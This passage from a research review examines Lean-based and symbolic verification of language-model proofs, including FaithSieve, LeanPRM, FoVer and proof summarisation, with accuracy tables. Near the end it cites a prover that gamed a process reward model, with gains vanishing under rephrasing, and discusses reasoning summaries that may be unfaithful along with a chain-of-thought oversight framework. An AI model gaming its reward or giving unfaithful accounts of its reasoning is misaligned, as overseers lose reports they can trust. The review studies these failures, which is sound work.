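FaithSieve splits each step into smaller units. A language model picks out suspicious units, and each of these becomes a claim to check, such as "this new fact follows from what came before". Small units make it harder for a strong prover to reach the conclusion by a route that skips the mistake.

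Before a prover may work on a Lean statement, a language model scores how well it matches the prose claim:

score = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score.

Each part lies between 0 and 1. The premise and conclusion scores measure how much of each the Lean version preserves. The overall score covers matters such as whether the objects and the direction of an implication are the same. Because the parts are multiplied, one low score can make the total low. If a translator changes 118 to 108 and the conclusion scores 0, the total is 0 even if every premise is intact. Kimina's change from real to natural numbers might score higher. If "x is real" scores 0 and "3ˣ = 5" scores 1, the premise score is 0.5, and full marks elsewhere would give a total of about 0.71.

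Statements that score too low go back to the translator with a report on what changed. FaithSieve records a claim as inconclusive if no version passes, or if the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation, so failing to find a proof doesn't count as evidence of a mistake. Finally, a language model uses all the evidence to either identify the first faulty step or accept the proof.

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 expert-labelled proofs that GPT-4o had written for olympiad-style algebra and number theory problems. The table shows how often each version of the system gave exactly the right answer, which was either "correct" or the number of the first faulty step.

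| Version | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Faithfulness filter loosened or off | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Small units, but no Lean or arithmetic checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Checks on whole steps instead of small units | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Language model alone, reading the proof once | 72.3% | 53.7% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with unfiltered Lean evidence than with no Lean evidence. With the smaller Qwen model, most of the improvement came from dividing the proof into small units.

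The full system's main advantage was that it rejected fewer correct proofs. With GPT-5.4, it wrongly rejected 14 of 153, compared with 33 for the language model alone. Both versions accepted 8 of the 197 faulty proofs. On a second set of 200 university-level proofs, the full system accepted slightly more faulty ones, 6 of 70 compared with 4 for the language model alone. The filtered evidence therefore helped the system accept correct proofs and locate errors, but it didn't reduce the number of faulty proofs accepted. The full system also used about 137 times as many tokens per problem.

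Two experts audited 135 Lean statements and found 115 faithful and 20 unfaithful. The filter had accepted 105 of the faithful statements and 13 of the unfaithful ones, so filtering raised the share of faithful statements from 85% to 89%. That seems too small a change to explain a 10-point gain in accuracy, though 20 unfaithful statements are too few for a precise estimate. The reports sent back to the translator may account for some of the gain. The 13 unfaithful statements the filter accepted contained added assumptions, weaker goals or trivial claims, much like the silent corrections in FaithformBench. The filter also rejected 10 faithful statements, and Xu and colleagues showed that a system that revises after a false rejection may end with a wrong translation.

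Mistakes can also disappear before the translation into Lean. In a separate audit of 50 proofs, experts found that dividing the proofs into small units preserved the first error in only 43, even though the model was instructed not to correct anything.

### What differs between the settings

The rates from these studies are not directly comparable. FaithformBench inserts one small mistake into a sound step, so the surrounding text often makes the correction obvious, whereas students' mistakes include misunderstandings with no obvious repair. Half of FaithformBench's inputs are invalid, compared with about a tenth of the steps in LeanSide. LeanSide changed 19% of incorrect steps, but some of those translations were still false.

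The harm a repair does also depends on what happens after the translation. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a language model proposes a loop invariant, a condition that remains true each time a program repeats a loop, and explains in prose why it works. Another model translates each step of the explanation into logic. A manual review found 90 of 108 translated steps correct (83.3%). If the translation hides a flaw, the first model loses a hint about where its reasoning failed. But a separate check still tests the proposed condition against the program and can reject a wrong one even if every step of its explanation has passed. Safe has no second check for a prose step, so only the verdicts on other steps and the process reward model's score can offset a false verdict.

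## Lean verdicts used as labels on prose steps

Safe, LeanSide and FaithSieve all start from finished prose, which the translator can improve. In LeanPRM, a system by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, one language model instead writes each sentence of a proof together with a matching Lean step. Lean checks the step, and the verdict becomes the label on the sentence. The researchers then use the labelled sentences to train a verifier that reads only prose. A sentence can still get a false label, mostly when Lean rejects a step whose mathematics is sound.

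### How LeanPRM labels a proof

Most of the roughly 17,800 theorem statements come from two public collections of formal problems, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. A Claude model (Sonnet 5 for most statements, Opus 4.8 for an earlier part) tries once to prove each statement. Its instructions require each prose sentence to describe exactly what the Lean step beside it does. The sentences, read in order, must also form an ordinary proof that never mentions Lean. The model may not prove the main argument with one automatic command, because several claims in the prose would then share one check.

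The model never sees Lean's response. If it did, it would repair its mistakes or give up, and the dataset would lose the natural errors that a verifier needs to learn from. The model makes these errors without being asked to, because many of the theorems are hard. Since it writes the prose and Lean versions together, a mistaken idea will usually appear in both.

Lean then compiles the proof, and any error message points to a single sentence. A second model call takes the statement, both versions of the proof and Lean's output. If the proof compiled, this call checks that the prose states the same mathematics. If the proof did not compile, the call classifies the first failure as a mathematical error or a slip in the code, such as a missing bracket. It may repair a slip once, and the repaired proof counts only if Lean accepts it. It discards a proof if the two versions disagree.

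If a proof compiles, every sentence in it gets the label "correct". If it doesn't, the sentences before the first failure get "correct" and the rest get "incorrect". This procedure produced 13,940 labelled proofs, and 13,007 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, empty proofs and text that revealed the label. They dropped about 2,400 more after an audit. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) with 152,005 labelled steps, and no human labelled any of them.

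### One labelled proof

One training example uses the theorem that for every k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some n larger than N divides the sum of the kth powers of its own divisors. With k = 2, for example, n = 10 works because it divides 1 + 4 + 25 + 100 = 130. The model's attempt has five steps, with the prose shortened here.

| Step | Prose | Lean | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix any bound N. | `intro N` | correct |
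| 2 | Try n = 1, whose only divisor is 1. | `use 1` | correct |
| 3 | Two things remain to show: 1 exceeds N, and 1 divides the sum. | `constructor` | correct |
| 4 | Check that 1 exceeds N, although this need not hold in general. | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | incorrect |
| 5 | The sum is 1, and 1 divides 1. | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | incorrect |

Lean correctly rejects step 4, because 1 is not greater than every N. Step 5 is true and well justified, but it is labeled "incorrect" because it comes after the failure. The idea that breaks the proof is in step 2, which is labeled "correct" because Lean allows a prover to propose any number.

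Under an older rule, the error would be at step 2, and only step 1 of this proof would be correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison of step labels and result labels, defined a major mistake as a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Annotators marked the first major mistake, and every step from there on counted as incorrect.

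The wording of step 4 is another problem. Its full text describes the claim as the weak point of the construction, so a verifier could learn to look for such remarks instead of checking the mathematics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues filter out incorrect proofs whose failing step reveals the error with phrases such as "does not follow", but this proof passed the filter. Such giveaways are probably uncommon, because the filter removed only 2.3% of the incorrect proofs from this procedure, compared with 55.2% from an earlier version of the procedure.

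In another proof, the last of 19 steps only introduces the letter S for a sum. The step contains no error, but it is labeled "incorrect" because the proof stops there without reaching a conclusion. Four leading commercial models accepted all 19 steps.

### What the blind audit found

To test whether the Lean verdicts hold for the prose, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to judge the sentences without showing it the labels. This is a more direct test than checking whether the prose resembles the Lean code.

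In the first audit, Opus 5 read 100 proofs from the pool that still included formal failures. It had to name the first incorrect step, if any, and gave a usable answer for 99 proofs. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, so those labels look reliable, although a sample of 52 cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 10%. It found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect, which puts 43% of those labels in doubt.

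The researchers ran a second audit to find the source of the disagreement. The second-stage model had sorted the failures into ten classes, six for mathematical errors and four for failures of the formalization. For six of the classes, the researchers drew 30 steps that Lean had flagged. They asked Opus 5 to assume that the earlier steps were correct and decide whether the flagged step was true and adequately justified.

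| Class of the first failure | Flagged steps judged sound | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction (formal) | 28 of 30 | removed |
| Misapplied theorem (formal) | 26 of 30 | removed |
| Other formal failure | 26 of 30 | removed |
| Misused automation (formal) | 23 of 30 | removed |
| Unjustified assumption (mathematical) | 13 of 30 | kept |
| Invalid inequality bound (mathematical) | 13 of 30 | kept |

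In the four formal classes, Opus 5 judged 77% to 93% of the flagged steps sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure fell into one of these classes, about 36% of the incorrect proofs in the pool. But in the two largest mathematical classes, which they kept, Opus 5 judged 43% of the flagged steps sound. The researchers think most of these steps failed in Lean for formal reasons and that the second-stage model misclassified them.

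These figures allow a rough estimate of how many false labels remain. The two mathematical classes in the table make up about half of the incorrect proofs in the final dataset, and the second audit did not cover the other four classes. If those four have no false labels, about 940 proofs (22% of the incorrect ones) have a sound step marked as the first error. If they have false labels at the same rate as the two in the table, the number is about 1,850 (43%).

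The first audit points to the lower end. In the pool, formal failures with sound steps would account for about 30 of every 100 incorrect proofs. Subtracting those 30 from the 43 in which Opus 5 found no error leaves 13 among the 64 or so with a mathematical class, or about one in five. But the samples are small, and the audits measured different things, since a proof can contain a real error elsewhere even if the step that Lean rejected is sound.

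### Why a rejection is weaker evidence

When Lean accepts a step, the step has a complete formal justification, so the label on the sentence is wrong only if the sentence makes a different claim from the Lean version or depends on something that version does not check. Lean can reject a step for many reasons besides a false claim. The code may use an outdated lemma name or lack a small fact that any reader would supply, or the model may have chosen too weak a command.

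In a short proof that the researchers excluded, a single mistake in the Lean code puts false labels on three of the five sentences. The theorem is that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever d divides n. The model writes n = dk and uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, with x = 2ᵈ, y = 1 and m = k. The fact is true and gives the result at once, but the Lean line states the library's lemma in a form that the installed version does not accept. Lean fails at this third step, so this step and the two steps after it are labelled "incorrect".

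The second-stage model often cannot fix such a step because its instructions allow only superficial repairs. It is not allowed to replace one command with another or add a hint, even when the mathematics is right. With looser instructions, it might silently correct mathematical errors.

The class definitions probably add to the confusion. An "invalid inequality bound" is a bound with the wrong direction or without justification. If a sentence states a true bound that follows from the lines before it, but the Lean command is too weak to prove it, the second-stage model receives the sentence with an error message and may well treat the bound as unjustified.

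The "correct" labels also have a problem, though a smaller one. The researchers did not filter the first model's Lean code for `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof. They later found one training proof that contained `sorry` and had every step labelled correct. In an incorrect proof, if a `sorry` came before the first failure, the corresponding sentence would also be labelled correct without being checked.

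### One model as judge

All the audit figures depend on the judgement of a single model, Claude Opus 5. It belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, so it may overlook the mistakes they tend to make. It also achieved a balanced accuracy of only 81% on Hard2Verify and 82% on IMO-GradingBench, two sets of olympiad-level proofs with human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on correct proofs and on incorrect ones.

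Models that judge reasoning are often too lenient. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 of them on proofs by that year's leading models, and the weaker judges marked nearly every step correct. One process reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a model that checked answers to competition problems, which accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, but they also mention a judge with the opposite bias.

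A lenient judge would miss errors in the LeanPRM audit, making the "correct" labels look more accurate than they are and the "incorrect" labels look less accurate. Part of the asymmetry between the two could therefore come from the judge. But leniency does not easily explain the difference between formal and mathematical failures, because the same judge found far more sound steps among the formal ones. Removing the formal classes was therefore well founded, even if the exact rates are uncertain. Human experts could settle the rates by reading the disputed steps.

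### Training against human labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained small open models to read a theorem and its prose proof, label each step and give an overall verdict. They used reinforcement learning. For a proof with an error, the reward is

0.7 × C × I + 0.3 × V,

where C is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, I is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

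In the proof about divisors, a verifier that flags step 4 but accepts step 5 on its merits has C = 1, I = ½ and V = 1, so it earns 0.65. It can learn to score higher because its instructions include the rule that every step after an error is incorrect. The instructions give no such help with false labels. If Lean has rejected a sound proof at step 3, a verifier earns the full reward for marking step 3 and every later step incorrect, and nothing for accepting every step.

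For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the same model on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset, with the same recipe and number of updates. The table shows the scores of the 4-billion-parameter models. Each benchmark uses its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (all step labels right) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
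| Hard2Verify (balanced accuracy on whole proofs) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench (F1) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench (first error found) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench (balanced accuracy on whole proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

The LeanPRM verifier's largest lead over the PRM800K verifier is on LeanPRM-Bench, but this lead is the least informative. LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 held-out proofs, half of them labelled incorrect, from the same models and the same labelling procedure as the training data. If between a fifth and two-fifths of the proofs labelled incorrect have false labels, a verifier that judged every step perfectly would score only about 79% to 90%. The best of the four commercial models scored 80.3%, and all four disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs. Training on LeanPRM can teach a model the labelling procedure's conventions and regular mistakes,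 which raises its score on this benchmark without making it a better judge of proofs.

The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are more convincing because human experts labelled the proofs. They are good evidence that the model learned something about prose from the Lean labels. Practice in mathematics does not explain the gains, because a third copy of the model, trained to solve problems instead of judging proofs, judged proofs no better than the untrained model, even though its share of right answers rose from 30.0% to 47.5%.

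It is less clear that Lean's labels are better than human ones. The human-labeled dataset, PRM800K, contains short solutions to problems with a final answer, while LeanPRM contains proofs, so the two verifiers trained on different kinds of text as well as different kinds of labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. That comparison would help separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the text. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

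The practical gain was also small when the verifier chose among 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem. The LeanPRM verifier picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for random choice. The PRM800K verifier was of little use here because it accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only about 30% were correct. The commercial models, with no special training for the task, did much better than either verifier on both sets of human-labelled olympiad proofs.

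### The loss on ProcessBench

The PRM800K verifier leads by 8.1 points on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the gap comes from a different rule for missing justifications, but they have not tested this. The main datasets differ on that rule and on how they treat steps after the first error.

| Dataset | True step with too little justification | Steps after the first error |
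|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM | incorrect | all incorrect |
| Hard2Verify | incorrect | incorrect if they derive from a mistake |
| PRM800K | incorrect unless easy to verify | unlabelled in the main phase |
| ProcessBench | incorrect only if the solution's validity depends on it | unlabelled |

The entry for PRM800K follows the instructions that Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers, who in the main phase stopped at the first negative step. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues also asked only for the first error. If the LeanPRM verifier flags a harmless gap before that error, its answer counts as wrong.

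Two observations fit the explanation. The verifier did well on Hard2Verify, where annotators gave no credit for unsupported steps. In a longer training run, the number of cases where it objected too early rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three successive checkpoints.

However, false labels would produce the same pattern. A verifier rewarded in training for objecting to sound steps will also object too early on ProcessBench. The training data also changed between the first two checkpoints, so the trend does not isolate a cause. The researchers point out that reading the early objections could settle the matter. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with LeanPRM, because the solutions in ProcessBench closely resemble those in PRM800K. Training on LeanPRM raised the model's own score only slightly.

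### How useful training and false labels coexist

A verifier can learn from a dataset with many false labels, because it learns from patterns across thousands of proofs. By the estimates above, 9% to 17% of LeanPRM's proofs have a sound step marked as the first error. If such errors were random, they would mainly slow learning (see the earlier section on error rates).

Even some consistent errors may do little damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, test results stayed close to those with correct keys in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. The experiment concerned final answers, though, and some models were more sensitive to wrong keys than others.

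Zhu and Kang found wrong answer keys much more harmful, and they stress that errors in real data are often systematic and ambiguous. Lean's false rejections fit this description because they affect sound steps that are awkward to formalize. A verifier trained on these labels could learn to distrust a whole kind of argument.

The way the researchers balanced the data may give some false labels more weight. About 75% of the NuminaMath proofs are incorrect, compared with 6% of those from Lean-Workbook, so a verifier could guess the verdict from the style of the problem. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the rarer label within each source until correct and incorrect proofs are equally common. The 284 incorrect Lean-Workbook proofs therefore appear about 17 times each. Because the model rarely fails on these problems, false rejections probably make up a larger share of the 284 than of the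 other incorrect proofs, and the repetition multiplies them.

The longer training run hints that a verifier can score well even when many of its training labels are doubtful. Of its 1,582 updates, 750 used the pool that still contained the formal failures, and only the last 300 used the final dataset. Its verifier scored 79.0 on Hard2Verify and 71.8 on IMO-GradingBench, compared with 72.8 and 66.4 for the verifier in the table, which trained for 500 updates on the final dataset alone. The longer training may explain the difference, so this result is not an argument against filtering. But the scores alone would give a developer no reason to suspect that so many of the labels were doubtful.

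### Moving the verifier instead of the label

In their system, FoVer, Kamoi and colleagues train a verifier on formal steps labeled by a checker, then apply the verifier to prose. This avoids the problem of whether labels stay valid in translation, because each label is used only with the formal step that the checker judged.

The logic example from the first section, in which a model correctly derives B and then cites the wrong premise for C, illustrates the training data. For each step, the solver Z3 checks whether the premises and the negated conclusion can all be true at once. "If A then B" is written as ¬A ∨ B, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

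| Step | Formula for the solver | Can it be true? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| B follows | (¬A ∨ B) ∧ A ∧ ¬B | no | correct |
| C follows | B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C | yes, if A and B are true and C is false | incorrect |

The verifier trains on the symbolic steps and these labels, so no prose sentence has to match them. The dataset has 40,000 steps. Half come from logic puzzles checked by Z3, and half from formal proofs about school word problems checked by Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. To test one Isabelle step, the researchers replaced the proofs of all the other steps with `sorry`. A sound step can therefore be labeled correct even if it follows a mistake, unlike in LeanPRM.

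These labels stay true even when the formalization is bad. In one of the word problems, the formal version computes Simon's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to a current age of 57, which makes Simon more than 2,000 years old. The model's proof replaces the added amount with 83, and Isabelle rejects the step. The label "incorrect" is true of that formal step, even though the calculation is useless as an answer to the word problem. The same label could easily be false if it were attached to an English solution.

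Kamoi and colleagues ran two tests of whether the skill carries over to prose. On ProcessBench, they measured the verifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct step higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. They also had the verifier choose the best of seven solutions to each question. The table gives the percentages before and after training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
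|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, AUROC | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Best of seven, logic | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Best of seven, mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Best of seven, inference between sentences | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Best of seven, knowledge questions without mathematics | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |
| Best of seven, schedules, tracking and sorting | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |

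Training on symbols improved the detection of faulty steps in prose, with gains of about 10 points on ProcessBench. Most of the gains in choosing solutions are much smaller. A better verifier can improve the choice only if some of the seven solutions are right and others wrong. Each solution also gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one step scored too low can rule out a good solution. A newer base model, Qwen 3 4B, improved only from 86.5% to 87.2% on average over five benchmarks.

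Training also makes the verifier apply the strictness of formal checking to prose. In one prose solution, a step looks for a whole number x below 245/45 = 5.444… and rounds that limit to 5.44, which doesn't affect the answer. Llama scored the step 1.00 before training and 0.68 afterwards. Kamoi and colleagues recognize this strictness as a possible side effect of their method. Keeping the labels on formal steps makes them true, but it doesn't settle which standard the verifier should apply to prose.

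### What transfer says about the labels

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, also begin with formal labels but transfer them to prose before training. They take a chain of logical steps that a prover has verified, insert an error at a chosen point, and recompute the later steps as if the error were true. A language model then turns both the original and the altered chain into sentences about a fictional character. As in LeanPRM, every step from the first error onward counts as incorrect.

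They describe no check that the error survives in the prose. They tell the translator which steps are faulty and instruct it to preserve every claim but avoid words such as "invalid" and "unsupported", which would reveal the label. The missing check matters most for roughly a fifth of the examples, in which the faulty step may reach a true conclusion and only the route to it is wrong. In one of these, the chain skips the fact that a baker called Monkey Buns makes animal-shaped pastries and goes straight to the conclusion that baking brings him joy. The skipped fact follows from what the chain has already established, so many readers would accept the step as a shortcut. That fifth also includes the 6% of all examples in which the "error" is the repetition of a true step.

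Training a Llama model on 20,000 of these examples raised its F1 score on ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2, and the score was 10.0 after the first 5,000. This F1 score combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions, and it is close to zero if either accuracy is. The model could therefore start with a low score and still be somewhat able to tell good steps from bad ones. Kamoi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 67.4% for the same base model on the same benchmark. AUROC does not depend on the verifier's threshold for calling a step correct, so part of the rise in F1 may come from a better threshold. The final score is still low compared with the 74.3 scored by the untrained Qwen model in the LeanPRM study.

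The results on logic problems are mixed too. When choosing among eight solutions, the trained Llama verifier was right 59.1% of the time on average, up from 52.8% before training. Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4% for majority vote, but the seven scores it is based on average 60.9%, so the vote did better than the verifier. With Qwen, the verifier did better, scoring 61.5% to the vote's 54.0%.

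Better scores on human-labelled prose are evidence that the training labels carried useful information, but they do not show what share of the labels is true, because training can succeed despite false ones. True labels also do not guarantee better results. FoVer's labels are exact for the formal steps, yet after training its Llama verifier was slightly worse at choosing answers to one set of competition problems (53.6%, down from 54.4%).

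How much a false label matters therefore depends on how the label is used. A developer who only wants a verifier can test the verifier on proofs that experts have labelled, without checking every training label. But if the developer publishes the labels as a benchmark, or shows them to readers beside the proofs, each false label directly misleads someone.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also suggest using their verifiers to reward provers during training. This demands more of a verifier than choosing among finished proofs, because training would push the prover towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model was trained this way against a process reward model, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the model's answers were merely rephrased.

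## Summaries of proofs and of model reasoning

LeanPRM pairs every sentence of a proof with a Lean step, so the prose covers the whole argument. Many readers want something shorter, so they are given a summary that leaves out most of the steps, alongside a verdict on the full argument. Leaving out a step can make a valid proof invalid, even if every remaining sentence is true.

### Why deletion breaks a proof

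If every sentence in a text is true, the sentences left after a cut are normally still true. But a cut can make a proof invalid, because each step has to follow from the assumptions and the steps before it, and the cut may remove a fact that a later step depends on.

Take the theorem that if x is a positive real number and x² = 3x, then x = 3.

```lean
theorem root_is_three (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) (h : x * x = 3 * x) : x = 3 := by
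  have hne : x ≠ 0 := hx.ne'
  exact mul_right_cancel₀ hne h
```

The `have` line derives that x is not zero from the assumption that x is positive. The last line cancels x from both sides, which Lean's library allows only with a proof that x is not zero.

Suppose a model summarizes the proof as "Cancel the factor x from x² = 3x to get x = 3." The result is true in the theorem, where x is positive, but the cancellation is invalid in general because x = 0 also satisfies x² = 3x. A student who reuses the step in a problem about all real numbers will miss that solution.

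Omitting a fact from a summary does little harm if readers can restore it. Anyone who can still see the words "x is positive" can repair this summary. The repair is harder when the proof established the missing fact ten pages earlier, or when the summary also omits the theorem's assumptions.

Deleting steps can also hide a mistake. Suppose a second proof of the theorem cancels x "because 3 is not zero", which is a bad reason. Its one-sentence summary could still be identical to the first proof's. If a developer copies each proof's label to its summary, the same sentence gets both "correct" and "incorrect", and one of those labels must be false.

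### Three labels for a summary

Labeling a summary "correct" can mean that its conclusion is true, that it reports the checked proof accurately, or that it is itself a proof. Even in the small example, a summary can be correct in one of these senses but not another.

| Summary | Conclusion true? | Accurate report of the Lean proof? | Itself a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the factor x to get x = 3. | yes | yes, but incomplete | no |
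| x is positive and so not zero. Cancel it to get x = 3. | yes | yes | yes |
| x(x − 3) = 0 and x is positive, so x = 3. | yes | no | yes |
| Cancel the factor x, because 3 is not zero. | yes | no | no |

Lean's check of a proof supports only the label "conclusion true" for a summary, and only if the summary keeps the theorem's assumptions. Someone has to compare the summary with the Lean proof before labeling it an "accurate report". To label it "itself a proof", they have to judge it without relying on the Lean proof and decide how much a reader may be expected to fill in. Pistis, the system that checks Euclid's proofs, requires its segments to cover the whole written text, which a summary cannot satisfy.

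### From Lean steps to a short proof

*Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) presents a method meant to shorten a Lean proof without losing its structure. Its example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The Lean proof writes a as r₁ + r₁ and b as r₂ + r₂, states that a + b = (r₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + r₂), proves this in three rewriting steps and concludes that a + b is even.

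Before any translation, a language model writes a plain explanation of every definition and theorem in Lean and its mathematical library. It begins with the files that depend on the fewest others, so later explanations can draw on earlier ones. These explanations let the translator use a mathematician's words, such as "even", instead of repeating Lean's internal names.

For each command in a proof, software then extracts the assumptions and the goal before and after the command, along with any theorems the command uses. The system chooses a sentence template written by hand for that kind of command, and a language model fills in the gaps. For the command that introduces r₁ and r₂, the template has the form "Assume that … From now on, we will show that …".

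In the last stage, summarization, the system arranges the sentences in a tree, with the three rewriting steps below the claim they prove. The model first condenses each of the innermost groups into a short proof of its claim, then works upwards until one text remains. Each time, its input is only a small, coherent part of the argument.

### How accurate the sentences and summaries were

Hattrori's team tested the method with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, on 17 proofs from a Japanese calculus textbook. They had formalized the proofs by hand, following the originals closely. The proofs and their 21 supporting lemmas contained 1,242 steps. The paper's first author judged the translation of every step, both with and without the templates.

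| Judgement | With templates | Without templates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.05% | 53.95% |
| Error of logic or content | 5.15% | 2.50% |
| Too little information | 1.50% | 18.80% |
| Unnecessary or unsuitable wording | 3.87% | 24.40% |
| Lean code left untranslated | 0.40% | 0.40% |

The templates more than doubled the share of steps with a false description. Hattrori and colleagues explain that without templates the model referred much less to particular variables, assumptions and earlier theorems, so it had fewer chances to get them wrong. The translations made without templates would therefore have scored better on a test that counted only false statements, even though they were vaguer and far more likely to omit something necessary.

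The 38 proofs and lemmas average about 33 steps, so even at the 5.15% error rate with templates, a typical one has one or two false descriptions before it is summarized. The summary may leave these out, correct them or rely on them.

To judge the finished summaries of the 17 textbook proofs, the researchers listed 108 key points in the originals, such as a definition, an intermediate claim or the use of proof by contradiction. A summary earned one point for each key point it captured correctly and half a point for each one it mentioned correctly but incompletely. Summarizing along the tree scored 0.857, compared with 0.833 when the model received all the steps at once, a difference of two and a half points out of 108.

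A close reading showed a larger difference. Four of the 17 summaries made in one go contained reasoning that was not in the original proof, serious logical inconsistencies, or both. The researchers found no such problems in the 17 made along the tree. Even if 10% of summaries made that way had these problems, a sample of 17 would contain none about one time in six, so part of the gap may be due to chance. The key-point score hardly reflected the four defective summaries, so it is a poor guide to whether a summary is itself a proof.

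One of the summaries made in one go has a gap in its proof that 0 is the greatest lower bound, or infimum, of the positive real numbers. The proof has to show that the infimum is at least 0 and at most 0. The summary ends by combining these two halves and refers to a "prior conclusion" that the infimum is at least 0, but no earlier sentence states that conclusion. This gap is easy to repair because the summary does mention that 0 is a lower bound.

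### Lost conditions in the sample proofs

The paper also includes summaries of existing Lean proofs, and two of the three in its appendix omit a condition that a quantity is not zero. One of these two is about balls, the sets of points within a given distance r of a centre. A closed ball includes the points at exactly distance r, which an open ball leaves out. The Lean theorem states that the interior of a closed ball is the open ball with the same centre and radius. It assumes that r is not zero and that the points belong to a normed space, where one can add points and multiply them by numbers.

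The summary omits the assumption about r and states the result for any metric space, where only distances need to be defined. The result is false for the integers, where the closed ball of radius 1 around 0 contains −1, 0 and 1. Every set of integers is open, so the interior of this ball is all three points, but the open ball contains only 0.

The missing condition on r matters for the same reason as x ≠ 0 in the first example. The Lean proof cancels r from the inequality |c| · r ≤ r, where c is a number, to get |c| ≤ 1, which requires r to be positive. The summary treats every r ≥ 0 together and appeals to the "positivity" of a distance that equals r, but that distance is not positive when r = 0. In a normed space with more than one point, the theorem also holds for r = 0, but this argument does not prove it.

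The other example is an olympiad problem about two functions with f(x + y) + f(x − y) = 2f(x)g(y) for all x and y. If f never exceeds 1 in absolute value and is nonzero somewhere, then g never exceeds 1 in absolute value either. The summary's opening sentence omits the condition that f is nonzero somewhere. The claim is false without it, because if f is always 0, the equation holds for any g. The summary later uses a point where f is not zero, so an attentive reader could recover the condition, but someone who reads only the opening sentence would learn a false theorem.

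In the remaining example, a proof of Heron's formula for the area of a triangle, the summary keeps the assumptions but gives an invalid reason for one step. The Lean proof requires that 2ab is not negative, which is immediate because a and b are lengths. The summary instead derives this from 2ab being multiplied by the sine of an angle, which does not imply it. The summary also swaps the descriptions of sides a and b, but this is harmless because the formula treats them alike.

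We can't estimate an error rate from three printed samples, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the design encourages this kind of loss. Hattrori and colleagues compare repeated summarizing to a sieve that filters out trivial information, and a summarizer can easily mistake "r is not zero" for something trivial. They suggest marking the information that must survive, which would be a natural way to protect such conditions.

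### Model reasoning that readers see only as a summary

Current language models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and users may see only a summary of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) records what the main providers showed in May 2026. OpenAI returned summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic could return the reasoning in full, as a summary or not at all, and the default varied by model.

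Reasoning summaries are sometimes empty, which leaves nothing to label. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Under three prompt settings, the summaries were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although the models had used between about 1,700 and 3,500 reasoning tokens. The researchers scored only the final assessments because they considered the summaries too compressed to score as reasoning and possibly unfaithful.

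Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, propose that each claim about model reasoning should name the property it concerns, the artifact researchers examined, and the artifact's access tier, meaning how close it is to the model's own computation. The tiers are internal activations, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation written for users. For every link between the evidence and the claim, researchers should also state whether a test supported the link, a test failed to support it, or they assumed it.

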